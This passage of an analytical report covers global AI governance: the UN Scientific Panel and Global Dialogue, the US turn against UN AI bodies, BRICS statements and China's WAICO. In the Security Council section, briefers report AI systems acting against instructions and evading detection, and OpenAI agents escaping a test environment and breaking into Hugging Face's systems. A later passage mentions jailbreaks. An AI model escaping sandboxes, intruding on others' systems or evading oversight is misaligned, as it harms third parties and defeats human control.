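Zambia was an original sponsor of both 2024 resolutions, so having it as a partner makes the programme harder to dismiss as an anti-American project, whether or not Beijing chose it for that reason.

The programme mostly consists of meetings and training, such as the Beijing workshop of October 2025. Officials from countries with few AI specialists may learn a lot from them. They also meet Chinese suppliers and hear Chinese ideas about regulation. Most donor countries run their training programmes this way. A fair test would be whether the participants' governments can later assess AI systems themselves, including Chinese ones, rather than how many workshops were held.

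### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

In September 2024 the UN General Assembly decided to create two permanent forums on AI as part of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy annexed to the Pact for the Future. Diplomats from Spain and Costa Rica then led the negotiations over how the forums would work. *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), resolution A/RES/79/325, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025, seven months into President Trump's second term.

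The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General issues an open call for candidates and recommends members, whom the General Assembly appoints. He has to balance regions and genders and give "due consideration" to governments' nominations. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The nationality limit matters most for the United States and China, whose specialists might otherwise fill much of the Panel. UN staff cannot serve, and candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest.

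Each year the Panel writes a summary report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, based on existing research. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can warn that a safeguard is failing but cannot tell governments which law to pass. The resolution gives it no right to inspect laboratories or demand data from companies.

Governments, companies, researchers and civil groups meet at the Dialogue for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. At the second Dialogue, the co-chairs must also consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities for governing AI, which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. That review takes place in the Assembly session that starts in September 2027,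 when governments may also decide whether to continue either forum.

The Panel and the Dialogue both depend on existing UN resources and on voluntary contributions, which the UN must disclose. Both also exclude military AI, a limit that negotiators tightened late in the process. In a June 2025 draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), the words "non-military domain" described only the Global Digital Compact. The final version applies the limit directly to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue. The Panel can presumably still study how a terrorist might use a chatbot to make a pathogen, but it cannot study a state's own weapons programme.

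### The American break

On 24 September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. The Dialogue formally launched at the UN the next day, as IISD's *UN drives global cooperation on AI governance* reports.

The dispute came to a vote in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. China voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The Panel's powers had not changed since August 2025, when the Assembly approved them without a vote.

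According to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), which carried the UN's announcement, the 40 people selected came from more than 2,600 candidates. They chose two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist known for his warnings about advanced AI, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Neither is from China or an obvious advocate for Beijing's view of governance.

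### The first Dialogue in Geneva

The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It brought together more than 4,000 participants and representatives from 170 countries, according to Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired it with Egriselda López of El Salvador (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*).

The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). This suggests that China's emphasis on training and access matches what many governments want from the UN, and that diplomats who hear mostly from one another will underestimate how much researchers and civil groups worry about safety. The submissions came from whoever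 chose to write, so they are not a poll of the world's governments.

The Panel had released a preliminary report a week earlier, warning that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Its members had written it in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). One of them, Song Haitao, who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, gave a presentation on governance and reliability. According to a Chinese-language Xinhua report, he said that developing countries lack the capacity to evaluate systems, audit their safety and set standards, and that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had widened the gap. He presented open-source AI as a way to adapt the technology to local needs, and praised China for building capacity through the UN.

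Song's argument links capacity-building to safety more directly than most Chinese official texts do. A country that cannot test a model has to take the developer's word that it is safe. But Panel members are supposed to serve independently of their governments, and his praise for China was close to Beijing's position. That warrants some skepticism, as would an American member's praise for Washington's AI policy from the same platform.

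UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global governance mechanism and a pledge on child safety at the opening. He also pointed out the weakness in the civilian mandate, saying that "AI does not respect that line" and that the same models and chips had moved onto the battlefield. Annalena Baerbock, president of the General Assembly, said governments should protect children now rather than wait for all 193 members to agree on a framework. She also said a proposed UN fund for AI would have to wait until at least September and that it was too early to discuss sums.

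The meeting produced no binding agreement, and its mandate did not require one. More than 500 of the written submissions called for the process to continue after July. The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

### The Security Council in September 2026

The Security Council can make decisions that bind all UN members, but its meetings on AI have so far been debates. At the first, in 2023, China warned against letting AI become a "runaway horse", while the United States objected to the use of AI for censorship and repression, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

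France convened another session on 23 September 2026, and this time the briefings focused mainly on frontier risks. Bengio told the Council that some leading companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. He asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed common standards for measuring frontier systems' capabilities and secure channels for sharing warnings. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways to verify compliance.

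Clément Delangue, co-founder of the AI platform Hugging Face, told the Council that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment in July and broken into his company's systems, and that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model in its defence because comparable American tools had more restrictions. The case does not fit a simple division between American and Chinese camps.

The American government was much less interested in international rules than the American executives were. Kratsios said that the Council and similar bodies should focus on "sharing best practices to build domestic capacity" rather than establish a global regulatory scheme, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would keep its lead.

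Fu Cong called for better regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and for giving development and security equal weight. This was closer to what the briefers wanted, though his list was general and much like the safety point in China's 2025 Action Plan. The United States was also at odds with its allies. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wanted an international framework to regulate AI, and his British counterpart, Ed Miliband, said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026).

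### Why the American position changed

The change is partly due to the content of the texts. The 2024 resolutions were recommendations, whereas the Panel and the Dialogue are standing forums that could grow. American officials who fear that these forums will drift towards regulation could cite Guterres's call for a governance mechanism and the "common understandings" due in 2027.

The details do not fit this explanation well. Kratsios said that UN bodies should share best practices and build domestic capacity, and A/RES/79/325 gives the Dialogue almost exactly that job. The Biden administration had also gone along with the September 2024 decision to create both forums. If their content were the main problem, Washington would have had good reason to object then, or in August 2025 when the Assembly settled the terms.

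A simple bloc framing does not explain American behaviour well either. The Biden administration restricted chip sales to China and criticised AI-enabled repression in the Security Council, but still sponsored China's resolution a year later. Under Trump, the United States voted against a panel that China had not designed and that most American allies supported. In the same week that Trump and Kratsios rejected global governance at the UN, American officials were discussing with China a system for notifying each other of serious AI incidents. If the United States had judged proposals mainly by who made them, it would more likely have worked with its allies and avoided cooperating with Beijing.

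The change of administration is the best explanation of the three. Trump's officials object to international regulation of AI, whoever proposes it, and are also sceptical of new AI rules at home. The timing does not fit this explanation perfectly, because the administration let the August 2025 resolution pass without a vote and then attacked the idea behind it within a month. It may not have thought the text worth opposing until the forums began to take shape.

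The race narrative could still have mattered indirectly. After boasting of a lead over China, Trump promised not to "stifle" AI's growth. If he believes that restraint would lose the United States its lead, he has a reason to refuse any regulator, French or Chinese. But he disliked international bodies long before he took an interest in AI. Because the race language and the new policy arrived with the same people, the UN record cannot show whether the race narrative or this older dislike explains the policy.

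China's steady support for a UN role over the same period is easier to explain, because it has required China to give up very little so far. Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can inspect a Chinese laboratory or delay the release of a Chinese model.

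## The BRICS statement on AI governance and the New Delhi Declaration

In 2024 the ten countries now in BRICS did not act together on the two UN resolutions about AI, but on 6 July 2025 their leaders issued the BRICS Leaders' Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Rio de Janeiro. In New Delhi in September 2026, they promised to implement it. Because BRICS works by consensus, the statement leaves out several things that some members wanted.

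### The steps before Rio

BRICS governments began their work on AI with research. In August 2023 Xi Jinping told their summit in Johannesburg that members had agreed to set up an AI study group within the BRICS Institute of Future Networks, a joint research body. By May 2025 Shanghai had a China-BRICS AI Development and Cooperation Center, shown in a photograph published with *BRICS leaders issue landmark statement on global AI governance* (Sun, 2025). The article, published by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, calls the Rio statement the first consensus document on AI governance from BRICS leaders. MLex's *BRICS leaders call for global efforts for AI governance at Rio summit* (2025) reported that AI governance had a significant place on the group's agenda for the first time.

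Brazil chaired BRICS that year. AI was one of three subjects with a separate document, alongside climate finance and diseases linked to poverty. D'Auria, writing for the Brazilian chairmanship's website in *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few* and in a report on the summit's close, says that three partner countries, Malaysia, Bolivia and Cuba, also endorsed the AI statement.

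### What the leaders agreed in Rio

The statement has 21 short paragraphs, each headed by a slogan such as "Stick to the Facts". BRICS leaders call their proposals guidelines and expect governments to apply them through domestic law, international frameworks and common technical standards. The statement sets no deadline, offers no money and creates no body to check progress. Like the UN resolutions, the guidelines cover only civilian AI.

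Most of the proposals come with a condition, or lack a detail that a government would need in order to act on them.

| Subject | What the leaders support | Condition or gap |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations | AI governance through the UN system | "Complementary roles" for other frameworks |
| Digital sovereignty | Each country's right to write its own rules | "While upholding fundamental rights", with no list of rights |
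| Access | Easier access to AI technology and "critical components" | No supplier, price or sum |
| Data | Access to good data for developing countries | Subject to laws on privacy, intellectual property and national security |
| Copyright | Protection against unauthorised use by AI, with fair payment | A "balance" with transparency and technology transfer |
| Open source | Open models and shared research | "In line with national policies and priorities" |
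| Work | Protection of workers' rights and well-being | No specific labour standard |
| Environment | Lower emissions, energy use, water use and electronic waste from AI | No targets |
| Misuse | Collective protection against malicious uses | No joint procedure |

The leaders use their strongest language about the UN, saying they want to avoid fragmentation and duplication of AI governance "at all costs". Twenty days later China proposed WAICO, which is outside the UN system. China could reply that the leaders also recognise a complementary role for "regional and multi-stakeholder frameworks" in the Rio text, but an organisation of governments that seeks members worldwide is not obviously regional or multi-stakeholder.

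The paragraph on digital sovereignty supports every country's right to regulate AI within its borders, develop its own research and protect its data. Elsewhere the leaders warn against "regulatory fragmentation", but they don't explain how to avoid it if each country regulates AI separately. A company selling the same chatbot in São Paulo, Mumbai and Shanghai could face three incompatible sets of rules, and each government could cite the statement in its defence.

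The reference to fundamental rights should give a little reassurance to some of the critics who think "sovereignty" protects censorship. In the paragraph on false content, the leaders list "incitement of social unrest" and loss of trust in public institutions among the dangers of AI-generated media. An election authority could use that language against a fake video of a candidate, but a government could also use it against a real video of a protest by claiming the footage is fake. The leaders also propose media education and privacy protection, which are less open to abuse, but they include no safeguard for political speech.

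On technology, the BRICS leaders' AI statement avoids the most combative phrases in China's Global AI Governance Initiative, such as "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures". It supports access to critical components, presumably including chips, and supports avoiding barriers to supply chains. Leaders object to coercive measures in the summit's general text, BRICS's *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025), where they condemn sanctions "contrary to international law" and complain that these deepen the digital divide. That paragraph doesn't mention AI or chips, so a member that buys American processors could accept it without directly attacking US export rules.

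The statement's support for open-source AI attracted the most attention in Brazil. *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI* (Cardoso, 2025), published by the public news agency Agência Brasil, led with it. The leaders support open systems because they help countries build their own expertise and let outside researchers inspect models for faults. They also favour specialised models that need fewer resources, which suit countries with little computing power. China also has a commercial interest in open-source AI, since its companies already supply open models to developing countries.

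### Safety and highly capable systems

The leaders want AI systems designed so that people can detect and prevent misuse. Their examples are fraud, computer attacks, cybercrime and data manipulation. These cover part of one frontier risk, large cyberattacks, but the leaders don't mention biological weapons. They say humans should keep "ultimate authority and oversight", but they don't explain how to test whether humans still have it, or what should happen if a developer finds that a system evades its instructions.

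One paragraph addresses artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people across most intellectual work, though the leaders don't define it. They ask for ethical research and responsible deployment, partly so that AGI can speed up economic growth in developing countries. They mainly fear that AGI "concentrated in the hands of a few actors" would increase inequality and create new forms of dependence.

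This goes further than China's Action Plan or either UN resolution, none of which singles out the most capable systems. But the leaders treat AGI as a problem of distribution. Their closest reference to loss of control is a general mention of "long-term risks", which governments are to address in line with their own policies and security considerations.

Concentration is a reasonable concern. If a few foreign companies control the most capable systems, a country that depends on those systems can do little when the companies raise prices or cut off access. But spreading such systems widely would also make it easier to use them maliciously, which the leaders oppose. Like China's Initiative, the statement does not resolve this conflict.

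### What the New Delhi Declaration added

The New Delhi Declaration of 12 September 2026 has one main paragraph on AI. According to Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026), BRICS leaders describe AI there as an "immense opportunity" and call for wider access to AI resources, energy-efficient systems, trustworthy technology and mitigation of "potential risks". They also commit to implementing the Rio statement. Hindustan Times' *Brics leaders vow crackdown on ‘scam compounds’, push for coordinated global rules* describes this as the declaration's central commitment on AI.

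BRICS ministers had already made this pledge in September 2025, when they used a joint media statement (BRICS, 2025) to reaffirm their commitment to implementing the Rio text. Foreign ministers repeated it in New Delhi in May 2026. The AI paragraph in the *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (2026) contains no timetable or list of tasks, and the sentences Mint quoted from the leaders' declaration match it almost word for word. In October, representatives of BRICS parliaments also supported equitable access to AI for the Global South, according to IANS's *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026).

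At the May meeting, members disagreed so much about the Middle East that India had to issue a chair's statement instead of a joint one. The statement records a member's reservations about the paragraphs on Gaza and the Red Sea but none about the paragraph on AI, which suggests that the AI paragraph required little of members.

The May paragraph also omits the United Nations, which the leaders had placed at the core of AI governance in the *Rio de Janeiro Declaration*. The quotations from September don't mention the UN's role in AI either, although the promise to implement the Rio statement indirectly includes it. India may have wanted the UN left out to avoid irritating Washington, which had been attacking UN governance of AI for a year. The drafters may equally have thought one reference to the Rio statement was enough.

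Some of the declaration's more practical measures lie outside its main AI paragraph. The Tribune's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation on growth* (2026) lists a channel for sharing information about security threats in the financial sector, and annual cyber exercises. The leaders present these measures as financial security, but they would also help modestly with one frontier risk, because officials who had practised together would be better prepared if attackers used AI to disrupt several countries' banks at once.

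Other measures are at an earlier stage. The leaders noted a proposal for a shared repository of digital public infrastructure, such as common systems for identity and payments. They also agreed to consider a fund for start-ups, which *Brics bets on AI, startups as India pushes innovation-led growth agenda* (Abrar, 2026) says "remains conceptual".

The most politically important phrase may be "sovereign and self-reliant digital ecosystem", which the leaders want BRICS to work towards. China can read it as a call for independence from American technology, while India can read it as a reason to avoid depending on Chinese technology too.

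### The silence on WAICO

The AI wording that Mint and The Tribune quoted does not mention WAICO, although China and Iran had signed its founding agreement in July and Russia has since accepted it. The leaders instead acknowledged the World AI Conference and its high-level meeting in Shanghai for their contribution to cooperation. The foreign ministers had used the same words about the conference in May, before WAICO existed, so the paragraph apparently was not updated over the summer to include WAICO's founding, the main event in Chinese AI diplomacy.

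BRICS is usually willing to mention members' own projects in its texts. In the May *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers' Meeting*, ministers took note of India's International Big Cats Alliance and of a mangrove alliance led by the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Indonesia, and appreciated China's contribution to a biodiversity fund. A sentence taking note of WAICO would have fitted easily.

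India or another member may have objected. Under a consensus rule a single objection is enough, and the Rio leaders' warning about duplication would have provided a polite reason. But China may never have asked for WAICO to be included, perhaps because it wanted to avoid a dispute with the host when countries were already signing up to WAICO elsewhere. Or officials may have kept a paragraph that nobody disputed. The omission therefore shows that BRICS had not adopted WAICO as a joint project by September 2026, but it is weak evidence that any member opposed it.

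The use of "congratulated" for India's summit and "acknowledged" for Shanghai's is even weaker evidence, because India was chairing the meeting and guests usually congratulate their host.

### India's summit as another venue

India hosted the AI Impact Summit, part of the series that began at Bletchley Park, in New Delhi in February 2026. The summit's declaration opens with a Sanskrit motto about welfare and happiness for all. Its seven pillars, or "Chakras", include developing human capital and broadening access to AI for social empowerment (AI Impact Summit, 2026).

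Those aims are close to China's language about capacity-building. *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), on the Indian public information site Vikaspedia, adds that the declaration emphasises respect for national sovereignty, another familiar theme. A developing country that wants help with AI but would rather not join a Chinese-led organisation could find much of the same language in the declaration.

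The Indian text also drew more support. *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), from the public broadcaster's News On AIR, puts the number of countries and international organisations endorsing it at 88, and Vikaspedia later gave 91. BRICS has only about 20 states, even with its partner countries, so most of the endorsers must be from outside the group. WAICO's agreement had 38 signatures in November 2026.

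The numbers measure different things, however. Endorsing the Indian declaration commits a government to almost nothing, because its principles are voluntary, as CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) notes, whereas WAICO's agreement is a treaty. A government might sign the declaration out of courtesy but spend a year on legal review of the treaty. Unlike the organisation China is offering, the summit series also has no permanent membership, so India offers only a venue and a set of themes.

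BRICS leaders praised both events in one paragraph. That was probably the easiest choice for most members, since a country such as Ethiopia or Indonesia has no reason to refuse training from either host.

### What the members want

China wants the United States to lift its chip controls and other countries to adopt Chinese technology. At the New Delhi summit, Xi announced that China would lead a BRICS open-source AI ecosystem, with cooperation on large language models, specialised training and an open AI community, according to Onmanorama's *BRICS Summit concludes with push for AI, resilient supply chains* (2026). This would put the Rio statement's support for open models into practice and place China at the centre of the arrangement.

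The UAE, by contrast, agreed with the Trump administration in May 2025 to build a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would run on American chips. A statement attacking American technology controls by name would have put that supply at risk, but a general call for access to critical components suits both buyers like the UAE and countries under restrictions.

Brazil's influence on the Rio text is clearest in the paragraph on intellectual property. Brazil's Senate had passed an AI bill in December 2024 that would impose stricter duties on riskier systems and make developers pay for copyrighted works they use in training. The Rio leaders likewise supported "fair remuneration mechanisms" and transparency about what goes into a model. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva told the summit that AI must not become "a tool of manipulation in the hands of millionaires", as D’Auria reported. He was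 criticizing concentrated private power, so his criticism applies to American technology companies but would also apply to a dominant Chinese one.

India has chosen lighter regulation. Guidelines its government published in November 2025 rely mainly on existing laws instead of a new AI act. India's main offer to other countries is digital public infrastructure. Gopal Jain, who runs the Indian investment firm Gaja Capital, told Abrar that India could build AI platforms for the wider Global South as it had done with that infrastructure. Ashok Chandak, president of an Indian electronics and semiconductor association, called India a potential "trusted technology bridge" for developing countries. China wants much the same role, so the two largest BRICS members are competing to supply the countries that the group says it wants to help.

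The Rio statement is compatible with both Brazil's bill and India's guidelines because it leaves regulation to each country. That made agreement possible, but it also means that both countries can implement the statement without bringing their systems closer together.

India and China also disagree about who restricts technology. Narendra Modi told the New Delhi summit that the "weaponisation of technology and critical minerals" could hinder shared progress. The reference to technology would fit American chip controls, but Onmanorama linked the remark to concerns about China's restrictions on mineral exports, which better fit the reference to minerals. Modi spoke at the same session as Xi's announcement, so India was raising against China the same objection that China makes to supply barriers.

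### Outside reactions and the claim that BRICS is a bloc

The best-known American response to the Rio summit was President Trump's threat, made that same day, to impose an extra 10 percent tariff on any country that aligned itself with the "Anti-American policies of BRICS". The threat had little to do with AI, but it was a clear case of bloc framing because the penalty depended on association with a group rather than on anything a particular country had done. It also gave members that trade heavily with the United States another reason to keep their joint texts mild.

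In *BRICS statement on global AI governance mirrors China's initiative* (2025), the consultancy Trivium China saw Beijing's influence in the text, and several provisions do match. The Rio statement and China's Initiative both support every country's right to develop AI, respect for sovereignty, a role for the UN, open source and human control. But the Rio statement goes further than the Initiative on copyright payments and workers' dignity, and it omits China's proposal for a testing system based on risk levels. Parts of the statement respond to Brazilian concerns about technology companies, so the text is not China's alone.

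Athialy (2025), in *17th BRICS Summit*, complained instead that the wider Rio Declaration mostly repeated old positions and lacked a clear road map. He directs the Centre for Financial Accountability, an Indian campaign group. He was writing about the whole declaration, but the repeated promises to implement the AI statement suggest that his criticism applies to that statement too.

Sandeep Shukla, a cybersecurity expert who directs a technology institute in Hyderabad, told Hindustan Times that India, which was chairing the summit, had not signed the UN cybercrime treaty that the leaders in New Delhi encouraged countries to sign. If a BRICS declaration doesn't get even its host to sign an existing treaty, it is unlikely to make members change their AI laws.

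Abrar nevertheless described the New Delhi summit as formalising a "bloc-wide approach" to AI. The Rio statement gives this some support, since members promised to seek a common position and coordinate in international forums, and they backed the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue on AI. No BRICS state voted against appointing the Panel's members in February 2026, but only two countries did, so the vote is weak evidence that BRICS members act together.

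BRICS is not a bloc in the stronger sense on AI, because it has no common rules, no shared institution and no readiness among its members to make sacrifices for one another. Its members agree that developing countries should have more access to AI and more say in how the world governs it, as do many countries outside the group. They differ on regulation, on whose technology to buy and on how far to accommodate the United States. Western officials who treat the group as a Chinese instrument overlook those differences, and so do Chinese officials who present its texts as the united position of the Global South.

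China will chair BRICS in 2027 and host the next summit. Its diplomats could then propose a sentence welcoming WAICO, and India could object.

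## The World AI Cooperation Organization

WAICO goes further than the earlier declarations and action plans because it has a treaty, a headquarters and members. By November 2026, 38 countries had signed the treaty. The 37 that had signed by early August included seven of the ten BRICS members but no G7 or EU members.

### From proposal to signature

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 in his keynote speech at WAIC, which also produced China's Global AI Governance Action Plan. Ma Zhaoxu, a foreign ministry official, said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. At the same conference Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, supported an international consortium to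 deal with emerging risks. China had not yet published a charter, so it was unclear how closely its organisation would resemble the consortium Hinton supported.

On 1 November 2025 Xi Jinping took the proposal to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Gyeongju, South Korea. APEC has 21 members, including the United States and Japan. Five members other than China have since signed: Brunei, Indonesia, Malaysia, Russia and Vietnam.

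On 17 June 2026, Chinese officials announced that they were stepping up preparations for the World AI Cooperation Organization (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The same day, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented the plan as a response to the Global South's call to close the gap in digital technology and AI.

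The signing followed a month later. According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Pakistan and Laos each sent a deputy prime minister who is also foreign minister, Kazakhstan sent a deputy prime minister who is also AI minister, and Indonesia sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs. These officials' roles suggest that their governments see WAICO mainly as a matter of diplomacy and economic development.

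Eight more countries signed at the end of July, bringing the total to 37. Dominica's ambassador signed on 30 July, and the ambassadors of Georgia and Tanzania and representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed the next day. The dates come from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). In November, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun gave the total as 38 but did not name the latest country to join.

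### Who decides and who pays

The fullest summary of the agreement is *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China. The summary's sources include a copy of the agreement on Digital Watch, a digital policy website.

Under the agreement, a Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can set up working groups and other subsidiary bodies, and admit any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation as an observer, so the United States could attend meetings without joining. SESEC mentions no similar role for companies or civil society groups, although the UN's Global Dialogue admits both and China's 2023 Initiative called for their participation.

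The Council's voting rule will largely determine how much control China has, but neither SESEC nor the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the signing gives the rule. If each member had one vote and a simple majority were enough, 20 of the 38 members could outvote China. If the Council worked by consensus, any member could block a decision, whether China or a small state such as Lesotho. If votes depended on financial contributions, China might dominate.

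The two accounts do not explain who will pay, either. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies, wrote in August that little was known about WAICO's functioning, funding or specific initiatives. Her comments appear in the institute's collection of expert views, *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026). Funding could matter as much as votes, because a Secretariat that depended on its host for its budget and staff would find it hard to publish a critical report on a Chinese model. One funded mostly by Washington would likewise hesitate to criticise an American company.

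SESEC and the ministry also leave out how many ratifications the agreement needs. China has ratified it and Russia has accepted it. If the Russian site Klerk.ru is right that the agreement took effect on 26 November, the threshold was probably low. A low threshold would let WAICO start work quickly, but it would also let a few countries make the early decisions about staff and procedure while the other signatories were still seeking parliamentary approval.

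WAICO was still being set up that month. Guo said China would push for the organisation to begin operating, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026). SESEC noted in its summary, written after the July signatures, that WAICO's leadership was not yet settled.

### Training, trade and standards

SESEC lists three priorities for WAICO, including capacity-building through training, joint research and policy exchanges. Another is a platform that would match countries that need AI products with countries that can provide them. For example, a Tanzanian health ministry looking for software to read X-rays could use it to find a supplier. Anadolu's *What to expect from China's global AI conference* describes the platform's purpose as removing barriers to practical cooperation. Any member could offer products, but China has by far the most to sell.

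The remaining priority is to help the UN carry out the Global Digital Compact and its development goals. SESEC does not explain how the two organisations would divide the work.

RCC lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making different systems work together and supporting open-source AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Algeria*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, also classifies the agreement under design and testing standards. Common standards would save money for small countries that cannot write their own. They would also help companies that already met them. If members adopted a test based on Chinese practice, a Chinese company could sell the same product across the membership with little extra work, while an Indian or American competitor might have to redesign its own.

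Chinese officials have changed their emphasis since the proposal. In July 2025 Ma said drafting guidelines would come first, but in November 2026 Guo said WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. They may have been describing different parts of the same plan. But training is easier to agree on than rules, and countries that signed for the training may have little interest in negotiating guidelines.

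### What WAICO could do about frontier risks

The agreement's aims include keeping AI "beneficial, safe and fair", and SESEC says WAICO is also meant to mitigate risks. Neither SESEC nor the foreign ministry mentions inspections, limits on training powerful models or a duty to report incidents.

In an earlier proposal for a stronger organisation, a contributor to Völkerrechtsblog, an international-law blog, compared China's 2025 idea with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. The contributor argued that WAICO should have the authority to harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance, as well as help countries obtain technology. The organisation that governments founded resembles this proposal on technology, and perhaps on standards, but it has no monitoring role in the published summaries.

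WAICO could still use the powers SESEC describes to improve safety testing. Blablová notes that studies have found some leading Chinese models more vulnerable than comparable Western ones to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. She suggests that WAICO could make AI safer internationally by encouraging more rigorous testing. A Kenyan ministry choosing between two Chinese models, for example, may have no way of knowing which is easier to misuse. A WAICO working group could run the same tests on both and publish the results, which would give developers that want to sell to member countries a commercial reason to improve. Some of the training could also teach officials to run such tests themselves.

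This would mostly help with models that are already on the market. It would help less with a system that escaped human control inside a laboratory, because outsiders would need to know about it before release. China is the only member with several laboratories near the frontier, so even a WAICO with inspectors would not cover American laboratories unless the United States joined or made a separate arrangement.

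### Xi's speech of 17 July

The day after the signing, Xi presented WAICO at the opening of WAIC and called it "an important milestone in the history of AI development", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He contrasted a symphony of international cooperation with a solo performance by one country, and warned of a "new historical injustice in AI".

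Xi's most specific promise was 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars for developing countries over five years. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reported the figure, citing the Chinese business magazine Caixin. If China divided those 1,000 places a year equally among the 37 other signatories, each would get about 27. Twenty-seven trained officials a year could make a real difference in Dominica or Lesotho, but not much in Indonesia or Brazil. The actual number per country would probably be smaller, since Xi offered the places to developing countries in general. The value of each place also depends on the length of the course, because a three-day seminar and a year of technical training could each count as one place.

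Xi also promised an AI-based weather warning system and centres for applying AI with regional groups. Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* lists these groups as BRICS, the Southeast Asian group ASEAN, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and the African Union, and names India among the countries the centres could involve. A country could therefore receive much of what Xi offered without joining WAICO. This makes it harder to argue that China is buying members, but also gives undecided governments less reason to sign.

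On safety, Xi called for greater awareness of risks and for AI to stay under human control. He said China would improve its laws, ethical guidelines and standards for applying AI to keep the technology safe, reliable and controllable. These commitments concern China's own regulation, and he set no deadline or threshold for frontier systems.

Xi also objected to stretching national security in AI and to putting one country's security above others', according to *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026), from the Greek technology site InfoCom. InfoCom linked the remark to American restrictions, which began to tighten in 2019 when the United States put the Chinese company Huawei on a trade blacklist. The Biden administration added the chip controls in 2022. By the end of its 2026 financial year, Nvidia reported that it was effectively shut out of China's market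 for data-centre computing.

The complaint was relevant to other countries too. Financial Express reported that on 12 June 2026, five weeks before the speech, the US government applied export controls to two of Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Until then, American controls had mostly affected chips and the machines that make them. Now a company in Brazil or Malaysia could see that Washington might also cut off its access to a finished model. Blablová thinks such rapid changes in American policy could make China look like the more predictable partner.

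Xi has a point that governments can use "national security" to justify almost any trade barrier, including China's own restrictions on rare earths. But his objection helps little with frontier risks. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, restricting access to it would be a genuine security measure, even if that also helped American companies. To judge a particular restriction, other governments would need evidence of what the model can do, and Xi did not propose a way to provide it.

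### Which BRICS members signed

Seven of the ten full members of BRICS have signed the WAICO agreement, six of them at the first ceremony.

| BRICS country | Signed the WAICO agreement? | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Yes | 16 July 2026 |
| China | Yes | 16 July 2026 |
| Ethiopia | Yes | 16 July 2026 |
| Indonesia | Yes | 16 July 2026 |
| Russia | Yes | 16 July 2026 |
| South Africa | Yes | 16 July 2026 |
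| Iran | Yes | 31 July 2026 |
| Egypt | Not among the first 37 | – |
| India | Not among the first 37 | – |
| United Arab Emirates | Not among the first 37 | – |
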